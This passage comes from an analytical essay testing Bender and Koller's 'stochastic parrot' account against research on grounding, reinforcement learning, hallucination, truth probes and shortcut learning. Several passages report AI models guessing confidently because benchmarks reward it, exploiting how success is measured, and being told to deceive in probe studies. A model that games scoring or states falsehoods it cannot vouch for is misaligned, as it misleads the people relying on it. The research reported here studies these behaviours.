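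A reader's interpretation also can't explain why some output passes a machine's check and some fails. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, rejects code with a missing bracket however a reader interprets it. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows its rules. Language models now write working programs and proofs that pass such checks, though people still supply the purpose by deciding which program or theorem they want.

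Bender could fairly reply that compilers and proof checkers work on form alone, so satisfying them isn't evidence that a model means anything. But that reply doesn't support the claim that readers supply the coherence, because code that compiles and proofs that pass a checker are coherent before anyone reads them. Explaining how the model produced that coherence requires a theory of the model.

### Are people stochastic parrots too?

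Critics of the account sometimes reply that people may be stochastic parrots too, since everyone learns phrases from others and repeats them. Bender's 2025 slides word the reply this way: "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?"

Bender's answer in the WHYY interview is that people reuse phrases "because they're meaningful to us", and do so with communicative intent. She thinks reducing human activity to its observable form, in order to claim that a model is as good as a person, devalues what it means to be human. The 2025 slides move from this question to dehumanisation, which for her includes failing to see that another person has an inner life and a point of view. One of her examples is a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas that compares language models to Deafblind people. She objects that the comparison likens people, specifically because of their disability,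 to something that is clearly not human.

The retort defeats the argument that language models mean nothing because they recombine familiar phrases, since people do that too and still mean something. Bender's answer avoids this problem by saying that people have intent and models don't. But the claim that models lack intent then needs separate support, because people also recombine phrases and do have intent.

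However, the retort isn't evidence that models mean anything. We each know that we mean things by what we say, and other people have bodies, needs and childhoods like ours, which gives us reason to think they mean things too. This reasoning doesn't extend to a language model, whose history is very different. Bender's concern about dehumanisation is largely independent of the dispute about models, because it would be wrong to treat people as less than human whether or not a chatbot had intentions.

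Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, grants that models lack human understanding and intentional consciousness, but calls this a tautology that amounts to saying an artificial intelligence isn't a human one. The claim that models lack intent isn't a tautology, however, because interpretationists dispute it and could turn out to be right. Lakel's complaint that the stochastic parrot account predicts little about what models can do is stronger. For example, someone who is certain that a chatbot intends nothing can't infer from this whether the next program it writes will run.

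## Does the argument apply to models trained on more than text?

Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only to predict text. Current chatbots also learn from pictures, from people's ratings of their replies and from programs that check their answers. Whether the argument applies to them depends on what Bender and Koller counted as more than form, and on how much the extra training changes a model.

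### The exceptions in the 2020 paper

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from form combined with "grounding data of some kind", to the extent that the data represent what speakers intended. They discuss several kinds of data that go beyond form, or might:

- Labels for how two texts are related, such as whether one entails the other.
- Perceptual data, such as photos that accompany the text.
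- Records of conversations that include signs of whether each one succeeded. Even a listener's eye movements or signs of stress could provide such a clue.
- Unit tests, if a developer has equipped the learner to identify and interpret them.

Bender and Koller left one case open, in which researchers had got GPT-2 to summarise articles by adding "tl;dr" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") at the end. Bender and Koller thought one could say either that such a system finds summaries without understanding the text, or that declaring what the cue stands for supplies a signal beyond form. Instruction tuning raises the same question on a much larger scale, because it pairs thousands of requests with responses that satisfy them.

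If a system is an exception to the argument, it could learn meaning as far as the argument goes, but it may still not have learned any. BERT, for instance, was trained on labelled examples but predicted the labels from accidental cues in the wording.

### Pictures, ratings, checked answers and tools

Photos with captions supply the link that was missing from Bender and Koller's example of the jumping dogs. An octopus with labelled photos of coconuts could pick a coconut out of a row of objects. This kind of training therefore counts against the meaning claim, and against the idea, part of the world-model claim, that a model has contact with the world only through text. Audio supplies such a link only sometimes. A recording of speech paired with its transcript links one form to another, but a recording of barking paired with the word "dog" links a word to a thing. None of this training gives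 a model any intent.

How much pictures add is less clear. Since text alone teaches models much of the structure of colour, pictures might mainly show models which word goes with which thing and supply facts that people seldom write down. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to train the same network on the same text with and without pictures. Comparing two commercial models isn't enough, because they usually also differ in size and post-training.

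Human ratings resemble the records of successful conversations. A rater who prefers the reply that answers the question provides some information about what the person asking wanted, which is the *i* in Bender and Koller's pairs (*e*, *i*). However, raters usually judge text on a screen and can prefer a recipe without cooking it, so their ratings reflect what they expect to work.

Ratings bear mainly on the intent claim and on whether a model represents its reader. A defender of the account can reply that ratings change which strings are probable without giving the system anything to say or making anyone answerable for what it says. In *Meaning making with artificial agents*, Bender (2024) treated intent as a matter of degree, writing that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity for communicative intent" and that some language systems have none. In slides for another talk, Bender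 (2024) argued that an agent which recognises only pre-programmed intents can't take full part in joint activity with people. That description fits a voice assistant with a fixed list of commands better than a chatbot that responds to requests its developers never listed, but the objection about accountability applies to both.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers comes closest to meeting one of the paper's conditions in full. When the task is to write a program, the developer runs unit tests and turns the result into a reward of 1 or 0, so the model doesn't need to recognise a test as a test. A program passes if it gives the right outputs for the tested inputs, so the reward depends on meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. In mathematics the reward depends less directly on meaning, because the checker often just compares the final answer with a stored one. This kind of training is relevant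 to the claims about meaning and copying, but a model can't learn from it what a coconut is.

When a model uses a tool, it writes a command, another program carries it out, and the result comes back as text. For example, a model can write some code, run it, read the error message and correct the mistake. Tools therefore provide some of the access to the outside world that Bender thinks a learner needs to test guesses about intent, although the results usually contain more information about a computer than about a person. Using a tool doesn't change the model's weights, so the result improves only the current answer unless developers later train the model on such episodes.

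Critics conclude that these stages tie a model's words to outcomes, which is true of code and much less true of ordinary conversation. The link in code is still enough to make some sceptical descriptions out of date. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes the outputs of language models as "shaped entirely by statistical regularities in text". The word "entirely" is wrong for a model whose weights depend partly on whether its programs ran correctly.

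### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Checked rewards could meet Bender and Koller's condition and still do very little. They might only make a model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

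pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 1 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90 percent of the time and the other never. Its average chance of solving a problem rises from 1 to 45 percent with one attempt, but falls from 92 to 50 percent if it gets 256 attempts and only needs to succeed once.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with about 7 billion weights, on olympiad-level mathematics problems they had kept out of the reinforcement learning.

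| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trends were similar for larger models, for programming tasks and for a model that also takes images. Given many attempts at 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the pretrained model solved 23, and the model further trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model instead improved results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods they tested make a model more efficient but leave its reasoning "bounded by" the pretrained model.

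This conclusion is a problem for the stochastic parrot account as well as for enthusiasts. If reinforcement learning adds no new ability, the ability to solve competition problems comes from pretraining, and a purely pretrained model is the kind of system Bender and Koller were writing about. The account could still explain the results if the rare correct answers were lucky guesses or recalled from the training text.

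Yue and colleagues checked whether the model was guessing by reading its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. But one of the two competition solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer only because two mistakes cancel out. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, rejects it and tries again. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 where its own formula gives 905, which brings it to the correct answer, 73. This may be luck, since Yue and colleagues chose the example from 2,048 attempts. The competition also took place months before Qwen2.5 came out, so the answer may have been in the model's training data. The other printed solution, about filling a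 grid with digits, is sound.

Later work disputes the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a small Qwen model on a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, and the model solved none of them even with 128 attempts per puzzle. After several stages of reinforcement learning on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. The starting model had already had some post-training, but that doesn't explain the improvement.

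*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more solvable problems became unsolvable, so the gains didn't show in the total. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model rarely finds the correct approach to a problem, training can settle on a wrong approach before the correct one appears in the sample.

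The two sides may also be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time would complete a 30-step problem about once in 44,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem about one time in five, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

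For the same reason, it means little to say that a solution was "already there" in the pretrained model if the model had only a tiny probability of producing it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens drawn completely at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

According to a survey of the field, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. The training makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its abilities. But *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), which studied a scheduling task and a number-sequence task, warns that higher scores may come from superficial strategies that exploit how researchers measure success, much as BERT exploited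 accidental cues.

Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights. They left open whether models could achieve more with much more training, or with training in which they act repeatedly and see the results. The findings therefore don't set a limit for current reasoning models, which have solved problems that no mathematician had solved.

In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender compared a language model to a Magic 8 ball, a fortune-telling toy, and said that when its output is correct, "that is just by chance". Sampling does involve chance, but chance alone wouldn't explain why a model's score on new mathematics problems rose from 10 to 28 percent after training on other problems.

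### "Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning"

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the parrot metaphor suited early language models but doesn't fit reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely a matter of behaviour. People often learn to reason by imitating others, and use methods whose principles they don't fully grasp. On this view, a system that imitates thinking aloud well enough to solve problems is reasoning, even without understanding.

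Critics of the stochastic parrot account rely most on the model's use of its own text. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write that 6 × 47 is 282 and 30 × 47 is 1,410, then add the two to get 1,692. It still predicts each token the same way, but the last step depends on numbers that weren't in the question. The critics argue that a parrot gains no information from its own utterances. They also cite a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they write intermediate steps.

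Kempt and Lavie concede that reasoning models lack grounding and common sense, and that this makes their reasoning brittle. They also mention experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning, so the answer doesn't always depend on the words in the steps. They object to the metaphor partly because people who think of chatbots as parrots may underestimate them, and so be more exposed to the risks and less inclined to demand regulation.

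The argument works against the popular idea that a language model is "just" a stochastic parrot. It is weaker against the 2021 definition, because a system that reasons without understanding could still be working without reference to meaning. Bender would also reject the word "reasoning". In a footnote to her encyclopedia article, she suggests that the system only models which word forms are likely, and that the people testing it interpret this as reasoning. She adds that claims about capabilities need a theory of how the system produces its results. That demand is reasonable, but the testers' interpretation can't explain the rise in Yue and colleagues' scores, because a program marked the answers.

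Kempt and Lavie also distinguish too sharply between pretrained models and reasoning models. The model that rejected a negative number of residents and started again had no post-training.

### Base models and deployed systems

Bender and Koller's argument applies as written to a base model, which has only been pretrained on text, and so do the objections to it. Nothing in the training shows the model what a coconut is, so the modest reading of the meaning claim is still plausible. The main complication is that web text already includes unit tests, translations and labelled examples, some of which Bender and Koller treat as more than form.

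For a deployed chatbot that has learned from pictures and checked programs, the argument no longer shows that learning meaning is impossible. How much meaning the chatbot has learned is a question for experiments, and the answer may differ between Java, colours and coconuts. The exceptions don't weaken the intent claim in the same way, because neither a photo nor a unit test gives a system a reason to tell anyone anything, and ratings do so only on some theories of intent. The modest reader claim also still holds, since better replies don't make people less inclined to imagine a mind behind them.

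Some of the account's defenders now make a similar distinction. According to the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has written that "AI systems", as distinct from language models, don't count as stochastic parrots. Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, prefers "stochastic flocks" to the parrot metaphor for agentic systems, in which models use tools to carry out tasks.

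The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) goes further and says that the phrase was coined for the pretrained stage and that today's models are nothing like that stage. This exaggerates the difference, because post-training starts from the pretrained weights, and Yue and colleagues' results suggest that much of a model's ability comes from them. But the article is right about the scope of the original argument. In her slides, Bender (2026) still describes the octopus as a learner "given access only to form". Applying its lesson to a chatbot trained on photos and working programs requires a further argument that this training leaves the chatbot in the octopus's position.

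## Does the account explain why models state falsehoods?

A system that tracks only which words go together should write whatever is plausible, so it should state fluent falsehoods when what is plausible is false. Nothing inside it should distinguish those falsehoods from its true statements, because the same process produces both. Bender and Inie hold a similar view of what they call undesirable output.

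Falsehoods in language models' output are easy to find, and researchers usually call them hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each invented a different one.

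The stochastic parrot account predicts answers like these. So does a statistical theory that makes no assumption about whether the system understands anything.

### Facts that appear only once

A learner can work out some facts from rules, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, without having seen the two numbers together. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well will get some arbitrary facts wrong, and they estimated how many.

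Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all of them true. In 20 million of these, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we take out one statement at random and search the rest for that person's birthday, we will fail to find it 20 percent of the time. This suggests, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that about 20 percent of the next birthdays people write about will be missing from the text.

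Now suppose people ask the model for birthdays in the same proportions. About 20 percent of the questions will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. For those people, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 days, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate will be 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9 percent, even if it never gets a familiar birthday wrong.

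Kalai and colleagues turned this reasoning into a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the middle terms add up to about 0.02, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. With only a thousand statements, the third term would be larger than 2, and the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

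Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they give a 30 percent chance of rain. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated, because the people who wrote the training text mostly gave dates. Pretraining tends to remove such mismatches. Kalai and colleagues show that if *δ* is not zero, scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions.

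The theory makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- There is only one way to state each fact.
- Nothing in the text helps to work out a missing fact.
- There are many more possible falsehoods than truths.

Real text violates the first two assumptions, which should make the problem worse. The 2023 version also assumed that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a relaxed version in which those probabilities can differ by a fixed factor.

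The theory doesn't cover all hallucinations, such as invented references. A judge fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research with cases a model had invented. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because most publications appear many times in a large training text, on their authors' CVs and in several indexes. A model might still invent references because it has too little capacity to store every title.

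These results make false statements weaker evidence for the stochastic parrot account. A person who knows what a birthday is but has to guess every stranger's would be wrong as often as the model. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal, superintelligent predictor would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text. Errors about arbitrary facts therefore can't show that a system lacks meaning or a model of the world.

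Models based on counts of word sequences, which do stitch sequences together, rarely hallucinated. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models mostly produce gibberish, which can't be false because it makes no coherent claim.

### Stating truths and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday result from a more general link between generating statements and judging them. They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model can take this quiz if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. They then prove that

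error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/*E* − *δ*,

where |*V*| is the number of acceptable responses to a question. For a birthday there are two, the right date and "I don't know".

In the example, the model classifies all the familiar birthdays correctly. For an unfamiliar one, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true one. The true statements it rejects make up 20 percent of the valid half of the quiz, or 10 percent of the whole quiz. Doubling that gives the earlier figure of 20 percent.

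The same link applies to errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" can use only the words "out of", which don't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Given equal numbers of sentences about men and women, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

DeepSeek-V3 made a similar mistake when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the word out letter by letter and found the single D.

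Mistakes of this kind are better evidence for the account than wrong birthdays are. The question contained all the information needed, and the model failed because of how it processes strings. But R1 also predicts tokens, and it succeeded, so predicting tokens doesn't necessarily cause the failure.

### Tests that reward guessing

A finished chatbot does not have to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a system combining a database of answers with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to every question that neither could answer. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that they persist after post-training largely because of how developers measure progress.

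Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still give a hallucination a higher score than "I don't know".

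They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure should expect to lose a point by answering.

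The argument is about incentives and would apply equally to a student in an exam. It is plausible, though Kalai and colleagues base it on the scoring rules and not on an experiment that changed them. A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in it distinguishes the answers it is likely to get right from those it isn't, which is incompatible with the strict version of the stochastic parrot account.

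### Truth and plausibility inside the model

Some evidence for such a distinction comes from a model's own probabilities. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained version was well calibrated, so the higher the probability it gave an answer, the more often that answer was right. Calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

A defender of the account can accept this result. People write more truths than falsehoods about most subjects, so plausibility is a fair guide to truth. A better test would use statements that are plausible but false, or true but implausible.

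Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the word "not" creates such cases. After "The city of Paris is not in", Meta's LLaMA-2-70B made "France" the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. The researchers measured how closely truth and probability went together across whole sets of statements, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with probability |
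|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

They then trained probes on the activity of LLaMA-2 models. One probe was trained to recognise plausibility, using text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. It did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on sets where false statements tend to be more probable than true ones. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better at detecting truth. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. The models therefore hold information about truth beyond how plausible a sentence is.

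To test whether the models use that information, Marks and Tegmark gave them a statement followed by "This statement is:" and shifted their internal activity along the direction found by a probe. They had trained the probe on statements about cities, with and without "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, the shift moved the model's verdict on false statements 85 percent of the way to its usual verdict on true ones, and the opposite shift moved its verdict on true statements 97 percent of the way to its usual verdict on false ones.

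The interventions are less conclusive than the probes because the test statements were all ordinary Spanish translations, for which plausibility and truth nearly coincide. Pushing along the plausibility direction also worked fairly well, at 70 and 54 percent. Repeating the experiment on statements containing "not" would separate the two explanations better.

### Where truth probes fail

Truth probes often stop working on statements unlike those they were trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. In layers 4 to 10, the probes got nearly every comparison backwards, so they had presumably learned something like association, such as the link between Paris and France. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both versions well. The network seems more likely to compute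 truth in stages than to fail to represent it.

Changing the task is a more serious problem. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally fail on others, and that probes trained on different tasks find directions with little in common. A model might then have many task-specific signs of correctness but no general representation of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general directions and directions specific to one domain. It cites a study in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percent of their accuracy on new material, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets did well across tasks.

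It is also unclear whether the probes detect truth itself. In another study, researchers told models to deceive, and the probes tracked what the models had been told to say rather than the facts. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they couldn't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about its own probes and finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

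The account's defenders can fairly say that a record of what people commonly assert is still a record of text, but such a record would have to be quite abstract. Few people have written that Paris is not in Peru, so a model has to combine what it has learned about Paris with what "not" does to a sentence in order to classify that one correctly. That is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of the meaning claim, under which nothing in the processing depends on what words mean.

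### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could avoid many falsehoods without representing truth if it could detect which subjects it has information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this ability in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and then in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

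They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features was active on Wilson Brown, an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine", but not on LeBron James or "Yellow Submarine". The same features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name.

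Changing these features changed whether the model answered. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions. It even refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but when they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up an answer. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

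The researchers had found the features in the base model, before any post-training. Chat training therefore seems to have put an existing distinction to a new use. (Anthropic researchers later traced a related mechanism, in which refusal is the default and a familiar name switches it off.)

Changing one of these features can turn a refusal into an invented answer, which is strong evidence against the idea that reliable and unreliable answers come from indistinguishable processes. A defender of the account could reply that a parrot would be good at recognising a frequently repeated name, since familiarity is a property of form. That seems right, so these features are weak evidence of meaning.

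Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that helps predict wrong answers. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is only moderately accurate. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on passages about things nobody has disclosed or established, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

### How often current models get facts wrong

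Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not change it. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it was wrong on about 12 percent and declined or only partly answered about 9 percent. The table compares this with earlier models, which were tested on an older and easier set of questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

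| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | older set | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | older set | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | older set | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is more than half, so the model still guesses more often than it abstains when it lacks the answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, though. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

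The two Gemini 3 models provide a rough test of whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro left about 19 percentage points more questions unanswered or partly answered than Gemini 3 Pro did. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld that many answers at random, its share of right answers would have fallen from 56 to about 45 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55 percent right, so almost all of the reduction was in wrong answers. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the newer model may also have learned more facts, but a system with no information about its own reliability could not abstain so selectively.

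### Is it bullshit?

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that these falsehoods should be called "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than "hallucinations". Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who don't care what is true, from liars, who have to keep track of the truth to hide it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his further condition that the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", as a student does by pretending to have read the book.

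Hicks, Humphries and Slater drop that condition for what they call soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead people about what one is up to. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, even when it is correct. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say anything true, and if it does have them, its design suggests that it aims to be convincing rather than accurate.

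Lacking any intention to say something true isn't enough to make ChatGPT's output bullshit, since a rock lacks that intention too. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge this problem and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the problem by defining bullshit by what a process rewards. If training favours text that seems convincing, whether or not it is accurate, the result is "bullshit without bullshitter". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents and proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is to truth. Researchers can then test for the indifference that Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer from the model's design.

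Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that a chatbot lacks the ulterior motive of Frankfurt's bullshitter. An actor rehearsing a part is indifferent to the truth of the lines, but isn't bullshitting. Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass tracks the Earth's magnetic field and so helps people find geographic north. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

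The first objection works against hard bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater defined soft bullshit so that it requires no motive. The compass analogy is a better reply, but a compass becomes unreliable near the magnetic pole. Next-word probabilities can likewise mislead, since the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" makes the sentence false. Routledge's defence is strongest when combined with Marks and Tegmark's finding that a model's activity can carry information about truth even where those probabilities mislead.

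Whether a model is indifferent to truth also depends on its training. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing a common misconception wherever people are likely to write it, so the charge of indifference fits a base model fairly well. Exam-style scoring rewards only correct answers but treats a false answer no worse than "I don't know". A student who guesses on such an exam would much rather be right, unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

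## Does the account explain why models are brittle?

A brittle system handles one version of a task and fails another that should be no harder. The copying claim, that a model recombines familiar sequences from its training text, predicts that the model will do best when the wording, the task and the right answer are all common in that text. It also predicts that the model will do worse when someone removes a telltale word from a question without making it harder.

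A system that applies a rule should be as reliable on rare cases as on common ones. A pocket calculator adds 4,718 and 2,956 as reliably as 2 and 2, although people have written down the second sum far more often.

The prediction doesn't follow from the meaning claim alone. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that Bender and Koller's argument by itself supports no prediction about tasks done entirely in language.

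### Shortcuts in tests of BERT

Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on language models, and part of their evidence came from Niven and Kao (2019), *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In that study's test, a system gets a claim, a reason and two further statements, and has to pick the statement that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77 percent, three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

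Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the two statements, without the claim or the reason. Nobody could solve the task properly from the statements alone, but BERT still reached 71 percent because some of their words correlated with the right answer. In 64 percent of the items, the word "not" appeared in just one of the two statements, and that statement was the right one 61 percent of the time. Other common words showed similar correlations.

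To remove the hints, the researchers added a copy of each item with the claim negated. When the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. "Not" then appears in wrong answers as often as in right ones. On the balanced items, BERT scored 53 percent at best and 50 percent on average, the score expected from guessing.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found another shortcut in BERT and three other models trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. In the training examples, a sentence made up entirely of words from the previous sentence usually followed from it. They counted 2,158 examples that supported this pattern and only 261 that contradicted it. They then wrote items on which the pattern fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't entail "The doctor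 paid the actor". The models mostly scored below 10 percent on these items, where guessing would give 50. BERT got none right when the subject and object had simply changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

People also found the items fairly hard, with 95 online participants averaging 76 percent. But they did about equally well whether the shortcut gave the right or wrong answer, so they probably weren't using it.

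The stochastic parrot account explains these failures well. However, other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed but hadn't learned to use it for this task. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 examples of the kinds on which the shortcut fails, BERT did very well on new items of those kinds. The improvement partly carried over to kinds of sentence they had left out.

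The problem also shrank in later models, as *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports. Bowman complains that researchers kept citing the failures of old systems as if they applied to new ones. On one set of Winograd pronoun puzzles, BERT scored slightly below chance, but DeBERTa, a similar model from 2020, scored 96 percent. Bowman also objects to another result that Bender and colleagues had relied on, because the test's makers had used weak models to filter its items. Such filtering can distort scores by any amount, so a low score is poor evidence about what a system understands.

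### A shift of 13 letters and a shift of 2

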